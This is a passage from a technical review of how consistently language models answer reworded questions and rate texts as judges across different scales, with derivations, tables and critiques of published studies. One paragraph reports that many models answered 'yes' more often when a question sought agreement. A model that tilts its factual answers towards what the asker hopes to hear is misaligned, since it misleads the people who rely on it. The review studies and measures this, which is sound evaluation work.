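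Paraphrastic consistency, *P_C*, is the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem either both right or both wrong. Let θ be the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right. Two wordings are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)², so averaging over problems gives

$$P_C=\mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2\right]$$

The average of θ is the model's overall accuracy *A*, and the average of θ² is *A*² plus the variance of θ. Substituting these gives

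$$P_C=A^2+(1-A)^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance can't be negative, so *P_C* can't fall below *A*² + (1 − *A*)². At 80% accuracy this floor is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A model sits on the floor if it gets 80% of the wordings right on every single problem. It scores 1 if it gets every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest. The two models have the same accuracy, but rewording changes the first one's results constantly and the second one's never. (The floor assumes many wordings per problem. With five wordings, four right and one wrong, only six of the ten distinct pairs agree.)

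| Accuracy | Lowest possible *P_C* |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.905 |
| 99% | 0.98 |

A *P_C* of 0.91 is therefore good at 80% accuracy but nearly the worst possible at 95%. Srikanth and colleagues also report the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording, which equals (1 − *P_C*) / [2*A*(1 − *A*)]. This share is 0 when wording makes no difference and 1 when *P_C* is at its floor. On one of their four datasets, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a *P_C* of 0.901, so wording accounted for about 38% of the variance. DeBERTa had an accuracy of 80.5% and a *P_C* of 0.841, which puts the share at about 51%. Both are older models that the researchers trained for the task.

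*P_C* requires an answer key, which *C* does not, and it treats all wrong answers as the same, so BERT-large's Microsoft, Google and Sony would count as complete agreement. This makes no difference when there are only two possible answers. When there are many, wrong answers need not match each other, so the floor for ordinary pairwise agreement is lower, at *A*², or 0.64 for a model with 80% accuracy.

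### What each rewording demands

Equal answers are the right test for only some rewordings. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Example | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or word order | "Who wrote it?" and "Who is its author?" | Gives the same answer |
| Form of the question | An open question and a multiple-choice version | Gives the same answer, as text or as a letter |
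| Antonym or negation | "Is the door open?" and "Is the door closed?" | Reverses its answer |
| Translation | The same question in English and in German | Gives the same answer in either language |
| Implication | "Is it a spaniel?" and "Is it a dog?" | Never says yes to the first and no to the second |

Changes to synonyms and word order look like the safest ways to rephrase a question. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models, sets a strict standard by allowing only changes that keep a sentence true under the same conditions. ParaRel is looser. It pairs "is represented by music label" with "is represented by", which could also ask for a singer's agent. This pair still works in ParaRel because the restricted list of answers contains only record labels, but a chatbot answering freely could name the agent and be right. ParaRel also pairs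 "is developed by" with "was developed by", which have different answers if a program has changed hands.

Srikanth and colleagues accepted new details as long as the right answer stayed the same, so "the man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "the man got a discount". In a problem about whether it is okay to cancel a job interview, they rejected a rewording that changed the reason from being too lazy to get out of bed to being sick. Illness, unlike laziness, is a good excuse, so a model would have been right to change its answer.

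**Form of the question.** Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, tested five models on question types such as multiple-choice and true-or-false, and found significant differences in accuracy between types. These differences need not mean that a model contradicts itself. A list of options contains the answer, so a model may pick out Cardiff from four cities without being able to name it unprompted. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measures consistency across paraphrases of multiple-choice questions, where answers match by chance more often than in open questions, which raises the scores.

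**Antonyms and negation.** Elazar and colleagues note that a consistent model should complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" differently. Counting identical answers as agreement here would give a perfect score to a model that ignored the "not". With antonyms, the correct scoring depends on the pair. Exactly one of "open" and "closed" applies, but lukewarm soup is neither hot nor cold, so answering "no" to both "Is it hot?" and "Is it cold?" is consistent.

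Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested open and commercial models on yes-or-no questions reworded with synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement (such as "isn't it?"), and stronger phrases of that sort. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. For factual questions this is an inconsistency, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the asker hopes to hear. The models did especially badly with antonyms. A lean towards "yes" would produce this pattern, since a model that answers "yes" both when asked if a door is open and when asked if it is closed is consistent across synonyms but not antonyms. Some of these tendencies were already present before the later training that turns models into assistants, so that training can't be their only cause.

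In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) machine-translated ParaRel into 45 languages and had people review the translations for 11 of them. They compared paraphrases within each language and found much lower consistency outside English. Bad translations could cause some of that gap, so the human review matters. Comparing answers between languages has another problem, because a question about "the government" in German may seem to be about a different government than the same question in English.

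**Implication.** The answer to one question often constrains the answer to a related one, but not the reverse. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, asked models whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. A yes to one often goes with a yes to the other, but they point out that a person can object to euthanasia morally without wanting a law against it.

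A much harder case in their dataset was a pair of questions that GPT-4 had written as paraphrases. The first was whether it is "the government's responsibility to offer" undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship, and the second was whether the government should provide one. Someone may think that the government owes these immigrants nothing but that offering them citizenship would still be good policy. That person correctly answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, even though the two sound interchangeable. The opposite answers are much harder to defend, since a government should normally do what it is responsible for doing. The pair therefore belongs under implication rather than paraphrase. Moore and colleagues removed it, along with two others, when they read through the paraphrases of 657 English questions on controversial topics.

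### Value questions in 2024

Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open models with up to 70 billion parameters on more than 8,000 questions covering over 300 topics. They measured agreement across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They scored agreement by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, using a form of Jensen-Shannon distance. A score of 0 means no change, and about 0.46 is the worst possible score for a question with two answers.

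The large models were fairly consistent on all four comparisons, although earlier studies had found models inconsistent about values. They were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered the paraphrases or the related questions in English. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics. The chat version of Llama 3 had an inconsistency of about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and people's consistency also varied a lot by topic. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia may reflect the difference between morality and law.

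The comparison with people favors the models because the researchers had probabilities for the models' answers but only a yes or no from each person. A person who changed an answer moved the full distance between 0 and 1. A model whose probability of "yes" fell from 0.6 to 0.4 also changed its preferred answer, but it moved only 0.2. The scoring also gives good consistency scores to any model that assigns roughly even odds to every question.

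### Stable totals, unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is the most thorough recent test with factual and mathematical questions. It covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so it does not describe the models of 2026. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question, and the researchers discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that the meaning was the same, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. The tested models answered without sampling.

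The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result over all wordings. Each result is either "correct" or "incorrect", except that factual questions can also be "not attempted". The last column gives the share of questions on which at least two wordings led to different results.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority of wordings | Mismatch rate | Any conflict |
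|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |

Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In the third row it did not change at all, although the result differed on nearly a quarter of the questions. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorised test questions can't fully explain the differences, since models often failed on the original wording but succeeded on a paraphrase.

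The last row doesn't fit their description of the instability as mainly switching between right and wrong answers. The model was right on only 1.1% of original questions and 0.6% of majority results, so at most 1.7 of the 21.8 points can involve a correct answer. The other 20 or so are switches between answering wrongly and not answering. That difference matters to a user, but it doesn't mean the model knows the answer under one wording and not another.

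Their attempted remedy had a similar problem. They told models to paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Most of the change came from questions the model had previously declined to answer.

Larger Qwen 3 models had lower mismatch rates, as did models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. Both groups were also more accurate, which accounts for some of the improvement in consistency. Under the floor derived above, a model with 94% accuracy must have a *P_C* of at least 0.89.

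Some of the instability may come from bad paraphrases. Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic check on 98% of pairs from TruthfulQA but only 92.4% from GSM8K. GSM8K had about eight paraphrases per question, so if 7.6% of them are faulty and the faults fall at random, nearly half of all questions have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸ = 0.47). A fault need not change the answer, and the annotators may sometimes be wrong, so this does not explain away the 15.1% for GPT-4.1. However, the "any conflict" column is very sensitive to a few bad paraphrases. The mismatch rate is less sensitive, because a single odd version rarely changes the majority.

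Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It barely changed for weak models such as Llama 3 8B, which went from 13.7% to 13.1%. The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. This is convincing for the weak models, but between a third and a half of the mismatches disappeared for the two strong ones. That is only about a dozen questions per model, and the stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question. As models improve, a larger part of their apparent inconsistency may come from the test.

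### A judge that rewriting hardly moved

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes a test that changes the text to be judged but keeps the instructions the same. The judge, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, rated critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The experimenters then trained it on an expert's ratings and compared its ratings of the original critiques with its ratings of rewritten versions and Mandarin translations.

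Rewritten critiques got ratings extremely close to those of the originals, both before and after training. Ratings of Mandarin versions were broadly similar but noisier. The ratings were steady partly because the experimenters averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of sampling one digit. If a judge gives 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 3, and a rewrite swaps those probabilities, the most likely rating drops by a whole point, but the weighted average drops only from 3.6 to 3.4.

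The experimenters warn that stability under rewriting does not prove that the judge's ratings depend on the reasoning, because they could depend on superficial cues that survive the rewrite, as a confident tone usually does. Their results give some support to this concern. Rewriting hardly changed the untrained judge's ratings, but on one set of test critiques that judge gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It rated 10% of equally poor human-written critiques that highly. The trained judge gave none of these critiques such a high rating.

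## Agreement when the rating scale is changed

Inter-scale consistency is the agreement among ratings of the same item on different scales, such as 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. Researchers use different scales when they ask a judge for ratings, and readers often compare the results. Inter-scale consistency tests whether that comparison is safe. Measuring it also requires deciding which mark on one scale corresponds to which mark on the other.

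### Five judges and four scales

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) defined the measure in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, which appeared at the COLING conference in 2025. A judge *P* with parameters θ receives an instruction *c* and a scale λ, and returns a score *s*. To measure self-consistency, they draw *K* scores on one scale. To measure inter-scale consistency, they draw one score on each of *M* scales:

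$$s_1,\dots,s_K\sim P_\theta(s\mid c,\lambda)\qquad\qquad s_j\sim P_\theta(s\mid c,\lambda_j),\quad j=1,\dots,M$$

Self-consistency and inter-scale consistency are both measured by computing Krippendorff's alpha over the scores. The judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo and four open models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral, Zephyr and Tulu 2. All five were current around 2023, so the results describe an older generation of models.

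The judges rated texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 texts per criterion. They used four scales: 1 to 5, 1 to 10, yes or no, and a five-step Likert scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The factuality set, for example, paired 500 questions from TruthfulQA with one right and one wrong answer each. The prompt defined the criterion briefly, at length or not at all.

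With five samples per text at a temperature of 1, Mistral had the highest self-consistency. The other four judges were less self-consistent on the verbal and yes-or-no scales than on the numerical ones. Longer definitions tended to help, though without a clear pattern. GPT-3.5 wrote the definitions as dictionary entries, and the long one for harmlessness mentions pacifism and religious teachings, which may explain why it was of limited use for grading a chatbot's reply.

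Lee and colleagues measured inter-scale consistency on three pairs of scales. The two numerical scales, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, agreed best. Agreement was lower between the 1 to 5 scale and the verbal scale, and poor on every criterion between the yes or no scale and the 1 to 10 scale. Mistral was again the most consistent model, except on helpfulness, where GPT-3.5 matched or slightly beat it.

Some of this disagreement must come from sampling. An appendix gives exact figures for a subset of the harmlessness texts, which can be used to estimate how much. In correlation theory, the correlation between two noisy sets of scores can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This limit applies only roughly to alpha.

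| Judge | Pair of scales | Self-consistency on each | Rough ceiling | Inter-scale alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1–5 and 1–10 | 0.683, 0.801 | 0.74 | 0.678 |
| | 1–5 and verbal | 0.683, 0.366 | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| | Yes/no and 1–10 | 0.532, 0.801 | 0.65 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1–5 and 1–10 | 0.954, 0.961 | 0.96 | 0.942 |
| | 1–5 and verbal | 0.954, 0.835 | 0.89 | 0.908 |
| | Yes/no and 1–10 | 0.881, 0.961 | 0.92 | 0.788 |

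By this estimate, sampling could account for about four fifths of Llama 2's shortfall from a perfect alpha between the two numerical scales, about half between the 1-to-5 and verbal scales, and just over a third between the yes-or-no and 1-to-10 scales. GPT-4-Turbo is at about the ceiling except on the last pair.

Lowering Llama 2's temperature to 0.1 raised its self-consistency on the numerical scales to 0.951 and 0.997, but its alpha between those scales stayed at 0.688. A low temperature makes the ratings on each scale more repeatable, but ratings on different scales can still disagree. Repeating the prompt on the same scale at a low temperature would therefore not have revealed this disagreement.

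Lee and colleagues conclude that strong proprietary models are not necessarily consistent judges, but that conclusion rests on GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, was far more consistent than Llama 2 wherever the appendix compares them.

Lee and colleagues compared the judges' marks from 1 to 5 with those of GPT-4-Turbo, which stood in for human raters. Mistral's correlations with GPT-4-Turbo ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, and GPT-3.5's from 0.42 to 0.54. Averaging five samples raised Tulu 2's mean correlation from 0.23 to 0.33, but Zephyr's only from 0.30 to 0.33. They attribute Zephyr's small gain to its low self-consistency. This explanation seems backwards, because averaging reduces random error and should help the least consistent judges most. A more likely cause is that Zephyr's typical marks differed from GPT-4-Turbo's.

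Finally, they ranked the five models by consistency and by their scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model answers users' requests. GPT-3.5 scored highest on MT-Bench (8.40) but was less consistent than Mistral. Llama 2 scored lowest (6.27), yet its average consistency was only slightly below GPT-3.5's. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship, and answering requests well is a different skill from grading answers. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to choose a judge by how it ranks as a chatbot.

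### Which marks correspond

Lee and colleagues do not say how they made marks from 1 to 5 comparable with marks from 1 to 10 before computing alpha. For the yes-or-no pair, they write in a table caption that they "binarized" the ten-point marks, but they do not give the cut-off. They almost certainly converted the numerical marks too, because an alpha like GPT-4-Turbo's 0.942 would otherwise be very hard to reach. If a judge doubled every mark when it moved to the ten-point scale, and the texts were spread evenly over the five marks, its unconverted marks would give an alpha of only 0.24.

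The choice of conversion matters because there are at least two natural ones. A linear mapping matches the ends of the scales and spaces the other marks evenly between them:

$$s_{10}=1+\tfrac{9}{4}(s_5-1)$$

The alternative is to double the mark, which keeps it the same fraction of the maximum.

| Mark from 1 to 5 | Linear mapping | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6 |
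| 4 | 7.75 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The linear mapping from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale turns a 3 into 5.5, which no whole-number rating can match. A judge that doubles its ratings on the longer scale is coherent, but only its top rating agrees exactly with the linear mapping. If the conversion is doubling instead, a judge that gives the worst text a 1 on both scales looks inconsistent. Neither conversion is the correct one, since nobody told the judge how the scales relate.

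The mismatch may barely lower alpha. For the judge that doubles its marks, the linear mapping gives an alpha of 0.98 if the texts are spread evenly over the five marks, but only about 0.7 if they all earn a 1 or a 2, because the mismatch is then larger relative to the small differences between texts. Scales that start at zero avoid the conflict, because doubling a mark on a 0-to-5 scale gives the same relative position on a 0-to-10 scale.

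Rescaling answers can't restore an option that one of the scales lacks. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6, while the human reference data used 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the models' answers linearly, so "somewhat disagree" (3) became 2.6 and "somewhat agree" (4) became 3.4. A person could choose the neutral 3, but no single model answer could convert to it. The researchers chose six points to keep models from clustering in the middle, which is reasonable, but the missing option may account for part of any difference between models and people.

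### Words, ties and hidden thresholds

Verbal scales can also be ambiguous. The standard prompt in Lee and colleagues' study names a criterion, lists the options and asks the judge to rate a response. When the options include "Strongly Agree", the judge could read it as agreement with the claim that the response is harmless or as agreement with the response itself. A polite refusal to help with a crime and a polite offer to help might get the same rating under one reading and opposite ratings under the other. This ambiguity may partly explain why Llama 2's alpha was only 0.054, though GPT-4-Turbo seems to have handled it.

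Coarse scales also produce ties. If a judge gives two texts 7 and 8 out of 10, both may become a 4 out of 5, and no conversion can recover the difference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the two responses in each pair separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The response that GPT-4 preferred got the higher mark in 50.1% of pairs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama as judge, and in only 16.9% with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5. These percentages were much higher when ties also counted as agreement, so many of the failures were ties rather than reversals.

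A yes-or-no scale has an unstated threshold. Suppose a judge rates ten texts from 1 to 10, one at each mark, and answers "yes" to those it rates 8 or higher. If the experimenter counts 6 or higher as a yes, the converted ratings differ from the judge's yes-or-no answers on two texts, and alpha is 0.60, even though the judge applied the same standard throughout. A badly placed cut-off could partly explain the weak agreement between the yes-or-no and 1-to-10 scales in Lee and colleagues' study. An experimenter could test this by trying every cut-off and reporting the best alpha.

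Current models still differ in where they set the threshold for accepting an answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models the verified answer to each of 600 hard questions and asked whether another model's answer was correct. Accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3% across all prompts and models. On 124 items where almost all the set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Google model had written the answers, which may have made Gemini more lenient. The wording of the prompt also moved the threshold. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one.

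### Favourite numbers

Language models that rate text on a scale from 1 to 100 use some scores far more than others. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara collected 64,000 ratings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries. The ratings peaked at 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95. *CBEval* (2024) reports similar peaks in the grades that a model gave to 1,000 student essays, where 65 was the most common grade. People also prefer round numbers when they rate things, and models may have learned this pattern from human writing.

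These preferences affect comparisons between scales. Marks of 65, 75 and 85 out of 100 correspond to 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 out of 10, so a judge that often gives multiples of 5 will often land halfway between two whole marks on the smaller scale. Its rounding can then look like a change of judgment. The finer scale also did not improve accuracy with those older models. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.428 on the scale from 1 to 10 and 0.383 on the scale from 1 to 100.

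*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (August 2026) proposes measuring a model's preference for certain numbers separately and correcting for it. The researchers ask the model, in many different wordings, for a random number within the scale's range, and average the probabilities it gives to each number. These averages estimate how much the model favours each mark regardless of the text.

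The method assumes that a model favours the same numbers when picking freely as when grading. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) casts doubt on this. Models trained to follow instructions almost never chose multiples of 10 when freely picking a number between 1 and 100. Before that training, they chose them about as often as chance would predict. If a judge avoids 70 when picking at random but favours it when grading, the correction would push its marks further towards 70. One version of the August method puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number, which might reduce this risk. The risk is also smaller on a scale from 1 to 5, which has no multiples of 10.

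### The same order or the same mark

Even after conversion, the coefficient decides what counts as agreement. Rank correlation asks only whether two sets of marks put the texts in the same order. Pearson correlation asks whether the points lie on a straight line when one set is plotted against the other. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in its absolute-agreement form, asks whether the marks themselves match. For *n* texts and *k* scales, it is

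$$\text{ICC}=\frac{MS_I-MS_E}{MS_I+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_S-MS_E)}$$

Here *MS_I* measures the variation between texts, *MS_S* the variation between the scales' average marks, and *MS_E* the remaining variation. Suppose a judge gives five texts the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on one scale. The table shows three possible results on a second scale, after conversion.

| Marks on the second scale | Rank correlation | Pearson | ICC |
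|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

In the second row, the judge is always two points higher. Pearson correlation is still 1, because adding a constant keeps the points on a straight line. *MS_I* is 5, *MS_S* is 10 and *MS_E* is 0, so the ICC is 5/(5 + ⅖ × 10) = 0.56. How much the shift lowers the ICC depends on the texts. If the marks were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the first scale and two points higher on the second, the ICC would be 0.83 for the same shift.

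The choice of coefficient depends on how the marks will be used. A constant shift in the marks doesn't change how chatbots rank on a single scale. But the marks themselves need to match for someone who publishes only texts that score at least 7, or who compares averages from two papers.

### Three numerical scales and twelve people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC to compare scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues had compared scales with alpha, which also penalises a constant shift (it is 0.40 for the second row of the table above). Li, Zhao and colleagues wrongly describe that comparison as using Pearson correlation, which Lee and colleagues used only for the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo.

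Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 5,497 items from six benchmarks at a temperature of 1. The models could give fractional marks, and all the scales started at zero, which removes the conversion problem described above. Averaged over the models, the ICC across the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for the toxicity of short texts, but only 0.74 for the quality of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, the ICC was 0.48 for the small Mistral model and 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

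Li and colleagues infer that on ambiguous tasks the scale can change how a model applies the grading instructions. That may be right, but they report no exact repeats on a single scale. Judges in *Rating Roulette* varied a good deal on MT-Bench even when the scale stayed the same, so we can't tell from Li and colleagues' figures whether the disagreement comes from changing the scale or from ordinary variation between runs.

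Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items on all three scales, with sessions for the same dataset about a week apart. The table compares the students' average marks with the models'. The last row shows the average gap as a share of the scale's range.

| Measure | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC among people | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| ICC among models | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
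| ICC between people and models | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Average gap | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale and call 0–10 consistently the weakest. The evidence for preferring 0–5 is weak. With 150 items, a coefficient near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is larger than the gap between 0–5 and 0–100. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–5 on four benchmarks, 0–100 for sentence similarity, and 0–10 for MT-Bench, and each result came from only 25 items.

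The low figure for the 0–10 scale may be due more to the people than to the models, which agreed with one another best on that scale. Among the six male students, the ICC dropped from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six female students it stayed at 0.93. Agreement with the models fell by 0.088 for the men and 0.026 for the women. One or two men using the 0–10 scale unusually could account for most of this pattern.

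Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison for two of the judges at four temperatures and found the order of the scales fairly stable, although 0 to 10 was weakest in only five of the eight comparisons. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0 to 100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across the four temperatures, a larger difference than the 0.048 between the best and worst scales in the table.

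On open-ended work, the students agreed with one another much better than the models did. On MT-Bench with the 0 to 5 scale, the ICC was 0.899 for the students and 0.632 for the models. Part of this gap is because averaging twelve raters removes more error than averaging six. By the formula for pooled runs given earlier, six students would reach about 0.82, still well above the models. The inter-scale figures cover only the models, so they don't show whether students would stay closer to their own earlier marks than the models do when the scale changes.

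### What zero means

Newer models change their ratings less when the scale changes, at least on simple texts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. They used scales from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and converted all ratings linearly to the 1-to-7 scale. On average, changing only the scale moved a judge's mean error (its average rating minus the average human rating) by 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. The largest shift was 0.93 points.

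The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the trouble with toxicity ratings. Without it, the average shift was 0.07 and the largest was 0.29. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges took zero to mean "neutral". The linear conversion turns a 0 into a 4, which for the human raters meant "moderately toxic", so a judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean "no toxicity" seems to have overrated it by three points. If this happened with one sentence in ten, it would produce an average error of 0.3, close to the 0.31 they measured. The sentiment ratings support this explanation. A neutral sentence belongs in the middle of a sentiment scale, and for sentiment, −3 to 3 did no worse than 1 to 7. Long prompts that described each mark also reduced the problem.

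Ratings on the two finer scales were slightly closer to human ratings, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. This differs from what Stureborg and his colleagues found in 2024. Better models may be one reason, but the design also favours fine scales. The human reference was an average over ten or fifteen people, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't exactly match an average such as 4.3.

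Changing the scale could also change how the judges ranked. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best at rating sentiment on the seven-point scales and among the three worst on 0 to 100. Such rankings reflect small differences, since all the set-ups together had an alpha of 0.97 for sentiment and 0.96 for toxicity. When a paper tests judges on only one scale, which judge comes out best may depend mostly on the scale chosen.

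### Reversed scales

Scores are easy to convert when a scale is reversed. If 1 becomes the best mark and 5 the worst, a consistent judge's new mark is 6 minus the old one. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reverses a depression questionnaire with options from 0 to 3, listing the options in the opposite order and then subtracting each reversed score from 3. A judge that simply associates high numbers with good texts would fail such a test.

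A milder change keeps each mark's meaning and alters only the order in which the prompt lists the marks, which should make no difference. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats marking against a list of descriptions as an implicit multiple-choice question and moves each mark through every position in the list. Six judges on four datasets showed a statistically significant preference for certain positions, and the preferred positions differed between models. A judge may therefore be consistent across repeats partly because the same mark always occupies its preferred position.

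Personality questionnaires reverse some statements but keep the same rating scale. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet", and the scoring flips the second answer before combining them. Suppose a model's answers reflect a trait level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a lean of 0.2 towards agreeing with anything. "I am talkative" then scores 0.7 and "I am quiet" scores 0.3 after flipping, so the gap is twice the lean. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses this gap to compare 56 models with people. It concludes that a general lean in the answers, not a stable trait, accounts for the models' apparent consistency. The result held when the researchers removed reversed statements containing "not", so trouble with negation doesn't explain it.

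### One probability in several formats

A chance of 75%, a fraction of ¾ and odds of 3 to 1 are the same probability by definition, so a model that gives different values in these formats has contradicted itself. Converting words to probabilities is less exact and requires assumptions. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its conversions from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". But a fixed table like this may not suit models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models give the same expression a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true.

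The answer format strongly affects how certain a model claims to be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number, usually choosing 5, which meant "certain". *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also reports that stated confidence matched accuracy less well when models gave a probability directly instead of choosing from a set of ranges.

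*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three ways of asking five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. The researchers had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as interchangeable. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions, and 0.25 between labels and decisions.

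The correlations with the numerical format are low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to rank. The choice to answer or pass is a cleaner test because its threshold is known. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated such confidence.

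## Measuring distance between answers and the spread of answers

If we only count matching answers, 89% and 90% disagree as much as 10% and 90% do. Measuring the distance between answers allows finer comparisons when they are numbers, probabilities or whole texts. We can also use distances to work out how much of the disagreement between two wordings of a question is ordinary variation between runs.

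### From two marks to two distributions

The simplest distance between two marks is the absolute difference, |*x* − *y*|. A 4 and a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 are two points apart, which is half the scale's range. Dividing by the range makes distances on different scales comparable. The squared difference, (*x* − *y*)², gives more weight to large gaps. Suppose one judge changes its mark by one point on each of four texts, and another changes its mark by four points on one text and none on the other three. The absolute differences average 1 for both judges, but the squared differences average 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

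If we run a model many times or have access to its token probabilities, we can compare the full distribution of its answers under two wordings. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. Its most likely answer is "yes" both times, so comparing only the top answers misses the change. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study that presents each physics problem in four versions, describes this as a weakness of counting how often two versions get different answers.

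Two measures that do register the change are the total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions *p* and *q* over the same possible answers,

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_a|p_a-q_a|$$

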